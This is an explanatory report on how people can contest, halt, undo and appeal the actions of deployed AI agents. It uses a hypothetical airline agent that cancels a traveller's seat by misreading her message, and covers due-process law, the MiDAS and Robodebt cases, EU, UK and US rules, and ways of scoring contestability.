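# Measuring Contestability and Override Capacity in Deployed AI Agents

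## What does it mean to contest or override an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on the world, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy and adapt to changing inputs. Companies now let agents process refunds, edit shared files and change bookings, often without a person checking first, and some of these actions are mistakes. Contestability is the ability of people affected by an action to challenge it, have it reviewed and obtain a remedy if it was wrong. Override capacity is the ability of an authorised person to halt or replace the action before its harm becomes permanent.

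The deployer is the organisation or person who puts an agent into use and is responsible for it. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the term slightly more narrowly, leaving out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for what an agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another firm built the agent. The delegating user is the person who gives the agent its task. An affected party is anyone whose interests the action touches, even if they have never used the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the examples of a colleague whose work is altered by an agent's code change and a passenger whose trip is cancelled by somebody else's booking agent. These people have reason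 to contest consequential actions, which change something outside the agent's own working memory and matter to someone, such as cancelling a flight but not looking one up.

### The cancelled seat

In a hypothetical example, an airline's AI customer-service agent can change bookings. A traveller has a non-refundable seat on a Friday evening flight. On Tuesday at 14:02, she writes in the airline's app that she won't need the extra bag on her flight, "so please cancel it". The agent takes "it" to mean the flight, so it cancels her seat and, under the fare rules, gives her no refund. At 14:13, it sells the seat, now the last one available on the plane, to another customer.

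The airline is the deployer. The traveller is both the delegating user and an affected party. The man who bought her seat has a valid ticket and has done nothing wrong. He also becomes an affected party once anyone proposes giving the seat back to her.

Real airlines are close to this. Delta announced in *More control, fewer taps* that its app's assistant can cancel an eligible flight within the chat and submit a refund request or issue a credit in real time. The assistant handles only whole itineraries, so if it misread a request and no confirmation step caught the error, it would cancel the return flight too.

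### Explaining, stopping, undoing, appealing, recourse

The traveller might want several different things from the airline, and discussions of "human control" tend to run them together.

An explanation shows her what happened and why, in this case that the agent read "it" as the flight. That changes nothing by itself, but she can hardly argue her case without it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, even define contestability by the information a person receives, which has to be good enough to serve as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the outcome. The traveller's original message would probably be enough for both, while a log entry reading "customer requested cancellation" would be enough for neither and might well count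 against her. They also separate information about one decision from a justification for using the system at all. If the airline replies that its agent handles 99 messages in 100 correctly, that may be a fair defence of using the agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent handled her message correctly.

An action can be stopped only during its override window, which runs from the moment the action can first be noticed to the moment its effect can no longer be prevented. For the resale of the seat, this window lasted eleven minutes. A clerk who blocked the sale at 14:05 would not have restored the booking, but would have made it easy to restore. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025) distinguishes this kind of intervention from an emergency stop, which ends the process altogether, and from reconfiguration, which changes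 how the system behaves from then on. Herrmann's example is a driver who pauses automatic parking while a group of preschoolers walks past and then lets the car carry on. The airline's clerk does much the same by holding one seat. Switching the agent off for every customer would be an emergency stop. Rewriting its instructions so that it asks before cancelling would be reconfiguration, which would help future travellers but not this one. Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems, listing the ability to "disregard, override or reverse" an output separately from the ability to halt the system with a stop button.

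Undoing happens after the action and takes one of two forms. Rollback restores the state that existed before the action. Compensation is a second action that makes up for an effect nobody can erase, such as a refund or a seat on the next flight. Until 14:13 the airline can roll the cancellation back at almost no cost; after that, it can do so only at the buyer's expense. Actions that allow neither remedy at an acceptable cost are irreversible. Undoing does not require a complaint. A nightly check of cancellations against customers' messages could find and repair the mistake before the traveller knew of it.

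In an appeal, a person asks someone with the power to change a decision to review it after it has been made. Huang and Grote call the relationship between the person and the organisation adversarial because the person starts out believing that something went wrong, while the organisation may prefer that nobody find the error, since it could lose trust or face liability.

In machine learning, recourse usually means changing one's own circumstances to get a better outcome next time. For example, a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview goes to find an internship. The traveller's equivalent would be advice to write "bag" instead of "it", or to buy a flexible fare. Such advice may be useful, but it assumes that the original decision was sound. If the decision was a mistake, the person it harmed is the one who has to adjust. Huang and Grote add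 that recourse and contestation need different information. Recourse depends on things a person can change, whereas a challenge to discrimination often depends on things she cannot, such as race or age, so one explanation will rarely serve for both. The word "recourse" also has other meanings. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, point out that legal recourse means righting a wrong, for example through compensation, and the Australian government paper they studied used "recourse mechanisms" for avenues of appeal.

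### From authorisation to remedy

Shi and DiFranzo follow a single action through permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. Their audit of public documents found agents' actions far easier to trace than the means of answering for them. Lyons and colleagues describe the same process from the perspective of the person affected. Someone makes a decision, and the person learns of it, receives an explanation, finds a route to review and gets a new outcome, which may itself be open to challenge. Combined and simplified, the two accounts give a sequence of authorisation, execution, notice, possible halt, review and remedy.

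In the airline's case, the trouble begins with authorisation. The traveller gave permission to drop a bag, but the airline had given its agent permission to cancel any booking without asking, and nothing in the system compared the two permissions. Execution then took only a moment, but the record it left matters later. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, report a recommendation that such records include the inputs, the decision rules and the state of the model at the time. If the airline kept only the final booking status, its record won't show that the agent misread the request.

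How much a person can still do about an agent's action depends on when and how clearly she is told of it. A clear message at 14:02 gives the traveller eleven minutes to act, but with a vague one ("your trip has been updated") she may not find out what changed until she is at the airport on Friday. Public bodies have also failed to give adequate notice. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, of US states that used algorithms to make decisions about people without telling them that a decision existed, or without adequately explaining it or how to appeal.

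Halting an action requires someone who has the power to stop it and can be reached while it can still be stopped. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a checkpoint placed after a payment, a sent message or a changed record "records consent too late". An airline that asks "Are you happy with this change?" at 14:20 has placed its checkpoint after the change.

Even a traveller who knows what happened may never reach a reviewer. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users who had dealt with content moderation. Many of the 230 who appealed had difficulty, often because the platform gave no instructions. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports from the same survey that 245 people did not appeal, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no answer. Review can also fail because of the reviewer. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends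 in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* looking at the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A call-centre worker who can see only the agent's log and has no power to reinstate a seat falls short on at least two of these.

The last element is the remedy, which Lyons and colleagues list as a new decision, compensation for harm, or reversal of the effects. Terms of service can limit it considerably. In its AI Terms of Service (2025), Delta offers its AI tools "as is", limits its liability as far as the law allows, and excludes consequential damages. It also gives a contact for reporting errors and refers customers who need more help to a reservations specialist. If a wrong cancellation causes someone to miss a wedding, most of their loss is consequential. How enforceable such limits are depends on the country. The CMA reminds businesses that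 breaking British consumer law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and possibly an order to compensate the consumers affected.

"The path breaks at its weakest missing connection", Shi and DiFranzo write. In measurement, therefore, strength at one step does not simply offset weakness at another. A perfect log is no use to someone who never hears of the cancellation. The claim is perhaps a little too strict about halting, since a prompt and generous remedy can make up for a missed chance to stop the action. Nothing comparable makes up for failing to notify the person affected, unless the deployer finds the error itself.

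### Why it matters

One reason to value contestability is that people have a right to be heard about decisions that affect them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls contestation "a credible second look" and ties people's acceptance of decisions to the chance to question them and get an impartial reconsideration within a known time. The aim is not to guarantee agreement. If the traveller really had asked to cancel her flight and then regretted it, she would probably lose her appeal, but on this view the airline would still owe her a hearing. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest requires more than human intervention or generic opposition to the result. As Alfrink and colleagues summarise the argument, the person and the human controller have to exchange reasons about the specific case.

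The other reason is safety. Systems make errors, and errors that someone can correct do less harm. A challenge can fix a single case and also reveal a fault that affects many others. A group at Monash University warned the Australian government that without contestability, failing systems could go undetected for long periods. But complaints come only from people who notice a problem and have time to pursue it, and a forum run by the accounting firm KPMG told the same consultation that the burden should not rest solely with victims. Human reviewers also make mistakes. National Australia Bank raised the risk of bias and of decisions that nobody can reproduce. Alfrink and colleagues cite a sensible response from the legal scholar Almada, who suggests measuring how human-controlled procedures perform against fully automated ones.

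A system that serves one of the two reasons, safety and giving people a hearing, usually serves the other, but not always. An airline that quietly found and reversed nearly all wrong cancellations overnight would do well on safety but give passengers no chance to object. If it instead ran a courteous appeals desk with no power over bookings, every passenger could get a hearing, but the desk could not reverse any wrong cancellations.

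### From contestable design to a testable property

Most thinking about how people can contest or override automated systems predates AI agents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In 2017 Hirsch and colleagues, working on a system that evaluated psychotherapists, proposed that the therapists, who were both its expert users and the people it judged, should be able to correct its errors and record disagreement. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argued for "contestability by design", which makes a means of contesting automated decisions a requirement at each stage of a system's life.

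Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework to see how widely people shared such ideas. Submitters disagreed about whether contestability was an end in itself or a means to goals such as accountability or fairness. They agreed that its purpose was to protect individuals, and most imagined it working much as it does for human decisions, through internal complaints, ombudsmen and courts.

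Alfrink and colleagues drew the research together into a framework with five features of a contestable system:

- safeguards built into the system against harmful behaviour
- interactive controls with which people can correct or override decisions
- explanations of the system's behaviour
- ways to request human review and intervention
- tools that let affected people and third parties scrutinise the system as a whole

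The framework also includes six practices for organisations that build and run AI systems: safeguards set before development starts, development that invites dispute over design choices, quality assurance before deployment, quality assurance after deployment, risk mitigation such as training users, and oversight by third parties. It was presented as preliminary, with testing left to later work. It was written for decisions such as who gets a loan or a job. An agent often makes a decision and carries it out in the same moment, so the ability to halt and undo its actions matters more than it did for a rejected loan application.

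The framework's sociotechnical view, which assesses the people and procedures around a system as well as the system itself, does carry over. Treating contestability as a safety property depends on this view. Two airlines could use the same model, with the same tendency to misread messages, but handle its mistakes differently. One holds every cancelled seat for an hour and has staff who can reinstate it, while the other resells the seat at once and answers complaints within ten working days. The same error rate does more harm at the second airline. Shi and DiFranzo call the layer around a model that holds its permissions, logs, checkpoints and recovery tools the "harness", and they note that a model can do well on a benchmark while its harness gives it too much access. Herrmann likewise argues that the ability to intervene requires measures in the AI, the technical infrastructure around it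 and the organisation's daily practice.

This kind of property can be tested. An airline, or an outside auditor with its permission, could send the ambiguous message about the bag on a dummy booking and record whether the agent asks what "it" means, when the notice arrives, whether a clerk can hold the seat, and what the traveller ends up with. The results may be quite different on a Sunday night, when the same agent is running but the staff desk is closed.

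## What do due-process standards require?

An auditor who sends an airline's agent a test message on a Sunday night needs some standard for judging what comes back. The best-developed one comes from the law on how governments must treat people. Due process is the principle that a government has to follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in *Contestability*, traces it to Magna Carta in 1215 and notes that "fair procedures" has no firm definition. Judges keep coming back to much the same parts, however, and an auditor can check for each of them:

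- whether the person received notice of the action, in words she understood and early enough to respond
- whether she learned the reasons, including the rule and the evidence behind the action
- whether she could respond in a form she could manage
- whether an impartial reviewer considered her response and had the power to change the outcome
- whether all this happened before the loss or, if not, how long afterwards
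- whether winning brought a remedy that restored what she had lost

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that due process required New York City to give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, disclose its evidence and let them question witnesses. The hearing also had to suit the people it was for. As Bellovin explains, the Court thought most recipients could neither write an adequate submission nor pay someone else to do it, so the city had to let them state their case orally. By the same reasoning, an online complaints form meets the standard only if the people who need it can fill it in.

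### How much process is enough?

Six years later the Court took up a case in which nearly every part was present. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In March 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health. It then told him in writing that his disability had probably ended, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He disputed the finding in writing. In July he learned that payments would stop after that month. He could ask for reconsideration, then for a hearing before a judge, then for a further review, and after that he could go to court. If he won at any stage, he would receive back pay.

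Eldridge objected to the timing of the hearing, which came after the payments had stopped. He accepted that the same procedures would have been adequate if payments had continued until the hearing was over. He wanted something close to suspensive effect, the rule that filing an appeal pauses the contested action until the appeal is decided.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Powell (1976) wrote for the Court that what due process requires depends on three factors. The first is the private interest at stake. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, together with the probable value of extra safeguards. Courts weigh these against the third, the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards. The Court ruled against the claimant, holding that no evidentiary hearing was necessary before disability payments ended. It reasoned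 that these benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and that medical reports are easier to judge on paper than a witness's honesty.

A rough calculation shows how the test might work for an automated benefit cut. Suppose a state's software ends payments of $600 a month for 10,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly, and appeals take ten months. Each person wrongly cut off goes without $6,000 during the appeal. If a caseworker checked each case before the cut, at $40 per case, and caught three-quarters of the errors, 1,500 people would avoid waiting for a total of $9 million in payments. The checks would cost $400,000. If they delayed every cut by a week, the state would also pay about $1.1 million to the 8,000 people it had flagged correctly. Together these costs are far below $9 million, so the check is clearly worth having.

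If the software were wrong only 1% of the time, the same check would protect $450,000 in payments but cost nearly $1.8 million, and the state could reasonably argue for reviewing cases afterwards. So an agency that hasn't measured its software's error rate can't really tell how much process it owes.

Courts don't do this calculation explicitly, and it leaves out some of the harm. A tenant who loses her home in the fourth month does not get it back when the back payments arrive in the tenth. Powell accepted that Eldridge had at least a plausible claim that a wrongful cut could damage him in a way retroactive payments would not repair. For such a person the cut is an irreversible action, even though the state can reverse the ledger entry in seconds.

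### When software applies the rules

The balancing test was designed with human caseworkers in mind. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argued that the test works poorly for software, because finding out how a system works has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up over many cases. In the example above, an expert examination of the code might cost $500,000, or $250 for each of the 2,000 people wrongly cut off. A judge hearing one claimant's case is likely to weigh the full $500,000 against only that claimant's $6,000.

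Citron also worried about hearings, because officials tend to presume that the computer is right. Programmers also change rules when they translate them into code, without the public consultation that rule changes normally need. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Her proposals included audit trails that record which rules the software applied in each case, and requiring hearing officers to explain in detail how far they relied on its output.

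American courts have sometimes reached similar results with older law. Bellovin describes *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), in which people won on due-process grounds after Michigan denied them food assistance because a database wrongly listed them as fugitives. The Arkansas Supreme Court treated a new method of allocating home care as a rule that had to go through rule-making, and found that officials had introduced it without proper public notice. Bellovin doubts that giving claimants the source code would satisfy their rights, because with machine learning they would also need the training data, and even the developers may not understand the output. The training data may also contain other people's private information.

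Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* summarises more practical advice from a workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers. Before deploying a system, agencies should use real cases to test whether people can contest its decisions. Contracts should require suppliers to make their systems contestable and stop them from using trade secrecy to block a challenge. The workshop also recommended that software never replace the criterion in the law. For example, if a statute promises medically necessary care, a claimant must be free to prove necessity with facts the software never considered.

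These standards apply to governments. In 2021 the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for a right to contest significant AI decisions by private companies as well. American proposals at the time mostly favoured audits and impact assessments of whole systems. Those can find patterns that no individual would notice, but they won't show an airline that it misunderstood one passenger's request. Individual challenges cost money and could offset some of the savings that led the company to automate. Kaminski and Urban thought the right was still worth having if carefully designed, and they looked for models in processes companies already run, such as credit-card disputes.

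### Michigan and Australia

Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS that could find people guilty of fraud without human involvement. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it searched for discrepancies between claimants' records and employers' and sent each person it flagged a multiple-choice questionnaire. Many of these went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If the person did not reply within ten days, the system recorded fraud. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits, and the state collected them by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages.

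The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made on its own. In about 93% of them there had been no fraud.

People had a right to appeal throughout, but it did little good because notice had failed and the deadline passed while the letters sat unread. Even those who saw the questionnaire had a poor chance to respond, because it did not set out the evidence against them. Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 its Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their due-process rights, and a $20 million settlement followed.

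Australia's Robodebt scheme failed differently. From 2015 the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with annual figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the software often had only the yearly total, so it divided this evenly. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. The software would spread her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned A$500 a fortnight while reporting no income, and therefore as owing money. She then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

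The workshop in Lawfare warned against exactly this substitution of an average for the fortnightly income that the law required. Notice was also poor. Australia's Ombudsman found in 2017 that the first letters omitted the telephone number of the helpline set up to deal with them. But some people did reach an impartial reviewer. From March 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal held that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and set debts aside. The government neither appealed these rulings nor applied them to anyone else, and the scheme continued until November 2019.

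The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. According to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected some A$751 million of it. The government had to repay the money it collected, along with A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

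An auditor who had checked only whether appeals existed and whether the reviewer was independent might have passed Robodebt. The scheme lacked a remedy that could correct the rule as well as individual decisions. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fourteen specialists in AI regulation and design about a French algorithm that flags welfare recipients for possible fraud. The specialists considered the system partly from the position of a fictional recipient. They thought that, more generally, explanations and appeals would not work where the policy behind a system conflicts with the values those safeguards serve. They also distinguished individual challenges from collective ones. In Australia, people got their money back mostly through collective action.

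### What European law requires, and from when

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and binds companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must provide the human intervention and the chance to respond and contest described earlier.

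Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice widened this considerably. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise a person might have no one to challenge, since the bank would not know how the score arose and the agency would deny having decided anything.

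The other case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), began when a mobile-phone company refused someone a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the person could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Showing her how different data would have changed the result might meet this requirement, but a formula alone would not. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose.

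Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to make automated contract decisions easier. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights campaign group EDRi, noted that an early compromise text among the member states had dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on the wider package on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that final negotiations had to wait until Parliament settled its own position. The 2018 wording applies until a new law passes.

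Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them, does not apply yet. Neither does a related article that requires deployers to assign competent staff to oversee these systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed both duties because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

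Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a significant decision about her using the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The deployer guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that, unlike GDPR Article 22, this right still applies when a human makes the final decision. But it entitles her only to an explanation, not to a new decision.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 today. Under the amended timetable, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed to 2027 and 2028. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, so it does not have to explain its decisions. A claimant could reply that legislators who wanted to postpone Article 86 would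 have listed it as an exception.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, is the most detailed of these laws on appeals. An online platform that removes a post, suspends an account or cuts off someone's advertising income must give reasons and disclose any use of automation. All but small platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions, so software alone cannot reject a complaint. A user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must engage in good faith and pay the fees if it loses, but the body's decision is not binding.

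Schmude and colleagues observe that neither the GDPR nor this Act comes with guidelines for turning its provisions into system requirements. Article 22 of the GDPR lets a person contest a decision, but it doesn't specify what the log must contain or how quickly a reviewer must be able to reverse the action.

### British and American rules

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new provisions took effect in February 2026. Companies now have more freedom to automate decisions, provided they do not rely on sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell the person affected about any significant decision made without "meaningful human involvement", let her respond, and give her human intervention and a way to contest the decision. If an employee approves all of an agent's proposed actions without looking at them, the rules still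 apply, because that is not meaningful involvement.

The United States has no general equivalent. The March 2024 White House guidance that Bellovin quotes directed federal agencies to provide "timely human consideration and potential remedy" where practicable. An April 2025 memorandum replaced it but kept a similar duty to provide human review and appeals, where appropriate, for AI that the government classes as high-impact. Both documents address agencies rather than companies.

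Some states go further. California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Companies already using such technology must comply from January 2027. A business must generally let people opt out unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 before legislators postponed it, required that people be able to correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

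### Actions that nobody calls a decision

Most of these rules assume that someone makes a decision about a person and then tells her. An agent that misreads a message and cancels a seat, as in the earlier example, has done neither in any ordinary sense. That example is therefore a reasonable test of how broadly each rule applies.

| Rule | Does it bind a private airline? | Does it reach the cancelled seat? |
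|---|---|---|
| US constitutional due process | No | No |
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes | Perhaps, if losing the flight affects her significantly enough |
| UK automated-decision rules | Yes | Perhaps, for the same reason |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 86 | Only for high-risk uses | No, since flight bookings are not on the list |
| Digital Services Act appeals | Only if it runs an online platform | No, though they would reach a single deleted review |
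| California's regulations | Yes, above a certain size | No, since travel is not on the list |
| US credit-card dispute rules | They bind the card issuer | Partly, since she can dispute the charge |

The GDPR gives the traveller her best argument. No human was involved, the agent processed her personal data, and after the *SCHUFA* ruling a court would probably read "decision" broadly enough to include a cancellation. The ruling may also help when an agent reaches an outcome through dozens of small steps, because an early step can count as a decision if later ones draw strongly on it. Her argument is weakest on whether the effect on her was significant enough. The same cancellation might qualify if it made her miss a job interview abroad but not if it made her miss a weekend at the beach. The ten-euro phone contract case suggests that the sum need not be large, but that dispute was about the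 explanation, so it does little to settle what counts as significant.

Other agent actions fall outside Article 22. If an agent overwrites a colleague's code, it has not made a decision about the colleague, even if she loses a lot of work. The GDPR also exempts people acting for purely personal purposes, so if a friend's own booking agent cancels a passenger's trip, the passenger has no Article 22 claim against the friend.

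The Digital Services Act avoids much of this difficulty by listing the kinds of action it covers. A user whose post has disappeared does not have to prove that anyone made a significant decision about her. A comparable list for agents might include cancelling a booking, deleting a file, moving money or closing an account. So far, EU law barely recognises agents as a category. The July amendment to the AI Act mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

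Ordinary contract law fills some of the gap. An airline that cancels a passenger's seat without being asked has probably broken its contract, whatever software it used, and a court can order it to pay. The passenger gets a remedy and an impartial judge, usually months later, but contract law doesn't require the airline to give notice or reasons at the time. Companies can also set up appeals voluntarily. The best-known example is the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions for Meta. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* grants that such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but objects that they don't justify the company having that power. This objection is much weaker for an airline managing its own bookings than for a platform that governs public speech.

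Nearly all these rules are too slow for agents. The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to answer a request, but the traveller's seat was gone in eleven minutes. Card disputes come closest to suspensive effect. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a customer who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, and the issuer may not report her as delinquent for doing so. However, the Act does not require anyone to hold the seat during the investigation.

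## How has contestability been defined and scored?

The GDPR's right to contest certain automated decisions leaves open when a challenge should succeed. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) propose a definition of contestability for decisions such as loan approvals. Their definition holds the decision-maker to its own standards. If a bank aims to lend to people who will repay, an applicant can demand that it reverse a refusal that does not fit this aim. People can also object to the aim itself, or to discrimination, but the definition does not cover those objections.

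### When is a decision wrong?

The definition compares three decisions about the same person:

- The normatively correct decision depends on the fact the bank cares about. If *y* is 1 when the applicant would repay and 0 when she would not, the correct decision is simply *y*.
- The epistemically correct decision is the best the bank could do with the facts it has chosen to consider, such as income and debts. If *p(x)* is the true probability that someone with features *x* repays, and *τ* is the bank's threshold, the bank should approve when *p(x)* > *τ*.
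- The actual decision relies on the bank's estimate of that probability and on its records of the applicant's features. Either may be wrong.

Suppose a bank lends only if the chance of repayment is above 80%. Among people with one applicant's income and debts, 90% repay, but the bank's model estimates her chance at 70%, so the bank refuses. The refusal is epistemically incorrect, but it may be normatively correct by luck if she is among the 10% who would have defaulted.

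A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. Two weaker levels concern people similar to the applicant, and neither is enough to justify a reversal. Under "somewhere contestability", the model decides wrongly about someone similar, though perhaps not about the applicant herself. Under "somewhere inaccuracy", the model's estimate for someone similar is inaccurate, even if all the resulting decisions are right.

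Nobody can observe the normatively correct decision about a loan in advance, because the applicant has not yet had a chance to repay. An agent's mistake is often easier to establish. When an airline's agent misreads a traveller's message, the airline has the message on file and the traveller can explain what she meant.

### Why an odd explanation is weak evidence

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's data that would have produced a different decision. Freiesleben and colleagues generated some for a model trained on German credit records. The model rejected one applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382. This doesn't prove that the rejection was a mistake, even though asking for more money should hardly make someone a better risk. The mistake may instead be accepting the larger loan.

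A slightly adapted version of their counterexample shows how this can happen. A bank lends when the chance of repayment is above 50%, and its model doubles the true chance for weak applicants. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is correctly refused. A similar applicant with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and receives a loan. The first applicant has found a real fault in the model but still has no claim to a loan.

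They prove similar results for two other common methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple linear approximation to the model's behaviour around one person, so it might reveal that the model treats a higher income as a bad sign. This shows only that some of the model's estimates for similar people are wrong. Anchors finds a set of conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. If some people who meet those conditions clearly deserve the opposite decision, the model is wrong about at least one of them, but not necessarily about the person complaining.

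These results concern logical proof and do not measure how often an odd explanation accompanies a wrong decision. That may happen often enough to justify a second look. The researchers had let the credit model overfit, and it was right only 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. An applicant who gets a strange explanation from such a poor model has good reason to ask for a review.

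Huang and Grote use this lower standard, and some counterfactuals easily meet it. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had she been white, all else equal, she has strong grounds for complaint. But many counterfactuals are true at once, so the employer could truthfully tell her that a PhD would have got her the interview, and not mention race. Checking every possibility takes many tests because features can matter in combination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With three such features there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

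Counterfactuals reveal errors in a person's data only by luck, so Huang and Grote propose showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct. For other errors, they suggest letting people choose a limited number of what-if queries, with help from a caseworker who knows which queries are likely to matter. The limit is necessary because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it.

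### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. One is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about a person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and these can change individual decisions without changing overall accuracy. Suppose a bank trains 100 equally good models, and 65 reject an applicant while 35 accept her. Whether or not she deserves the loan, at least 35 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random had at least a 35% chance of getting her case wrong. This disagreement is a good reason to doubt the rejection, but it doesn't show which models are right, so it seems better suited to triggering a review than to deciding one. An airline could run a rough equivalent by giving its agent the traveller's message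 twenty times and counting how often it cancels the flight.

Incorrect data gives a refused applicant stronger evidence. If the bank trusts its model, and the model would have approved her with the correct figures, the bank can hardly defend the refusal. To check whether it would have, she needs to see her data and run the model on a corrected version.

The remaining kind is overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the model did not use. A student accused of cheating might produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The traveller might show that she booked a hotel at her destination a few minutes after writing to the airline. Someone then has to judge how much the new facts matter, and this often becomes a negotiation.

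A theorem in the paper supports considering such facts. It states that an ideal predictor makes no more mistakes on average when it has more information, but this is certain only when the threshold is 50%. Suppose a bank demands a 90% chance of repayment, and its applicants repay 92% of the time, so it approves them all and is wrong about 8%. The bank then learns that half of them are certain to repay, while the other half have an 84% chance. It now rejects the riskier half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 42% of all applicants. The bank is better off by its own standards, because its threshold implies that a default costs far more than a lost customer, but the rejected applicants are not. This problem matters less when people choose what evidence to submit.

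### A score between 0 and 1

These definitions help a reviewer decide one case, but a regulator may want to compare whole systems. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) reviews 92 papers and introduces the Contestability Assessment Scale for that purpose. An organisation answers a questionnaire about eight properties of its system. It then divides the points for each property by the maximum, multiplies the result by a weight, and adds the weighted results to get a score between 0 and 1.

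The two hypothetical airlines compared earlier show how this works. Airline A resells cancelled seats at once, and Airline B holds them for an hour. Suppose A also has detailed logs, outside auditors, and developers who use complaints to improve the agent every month, while B has thinner records and no auditors.

| Property and weight | Points | Airline A | Airline B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability, 0.30 | 0 for no explanations, 1 for approximate or after-the-fact ones, 2 for a model that people can understand by design | 1/2 → 0.150 | 1/2 → 0.150 |
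| Openness, 0.12 | 0 if nobody can contest, 1 if only experts can, 2 if end-users can | 2/2 → 0.120 | 2/2 → 0.120 |
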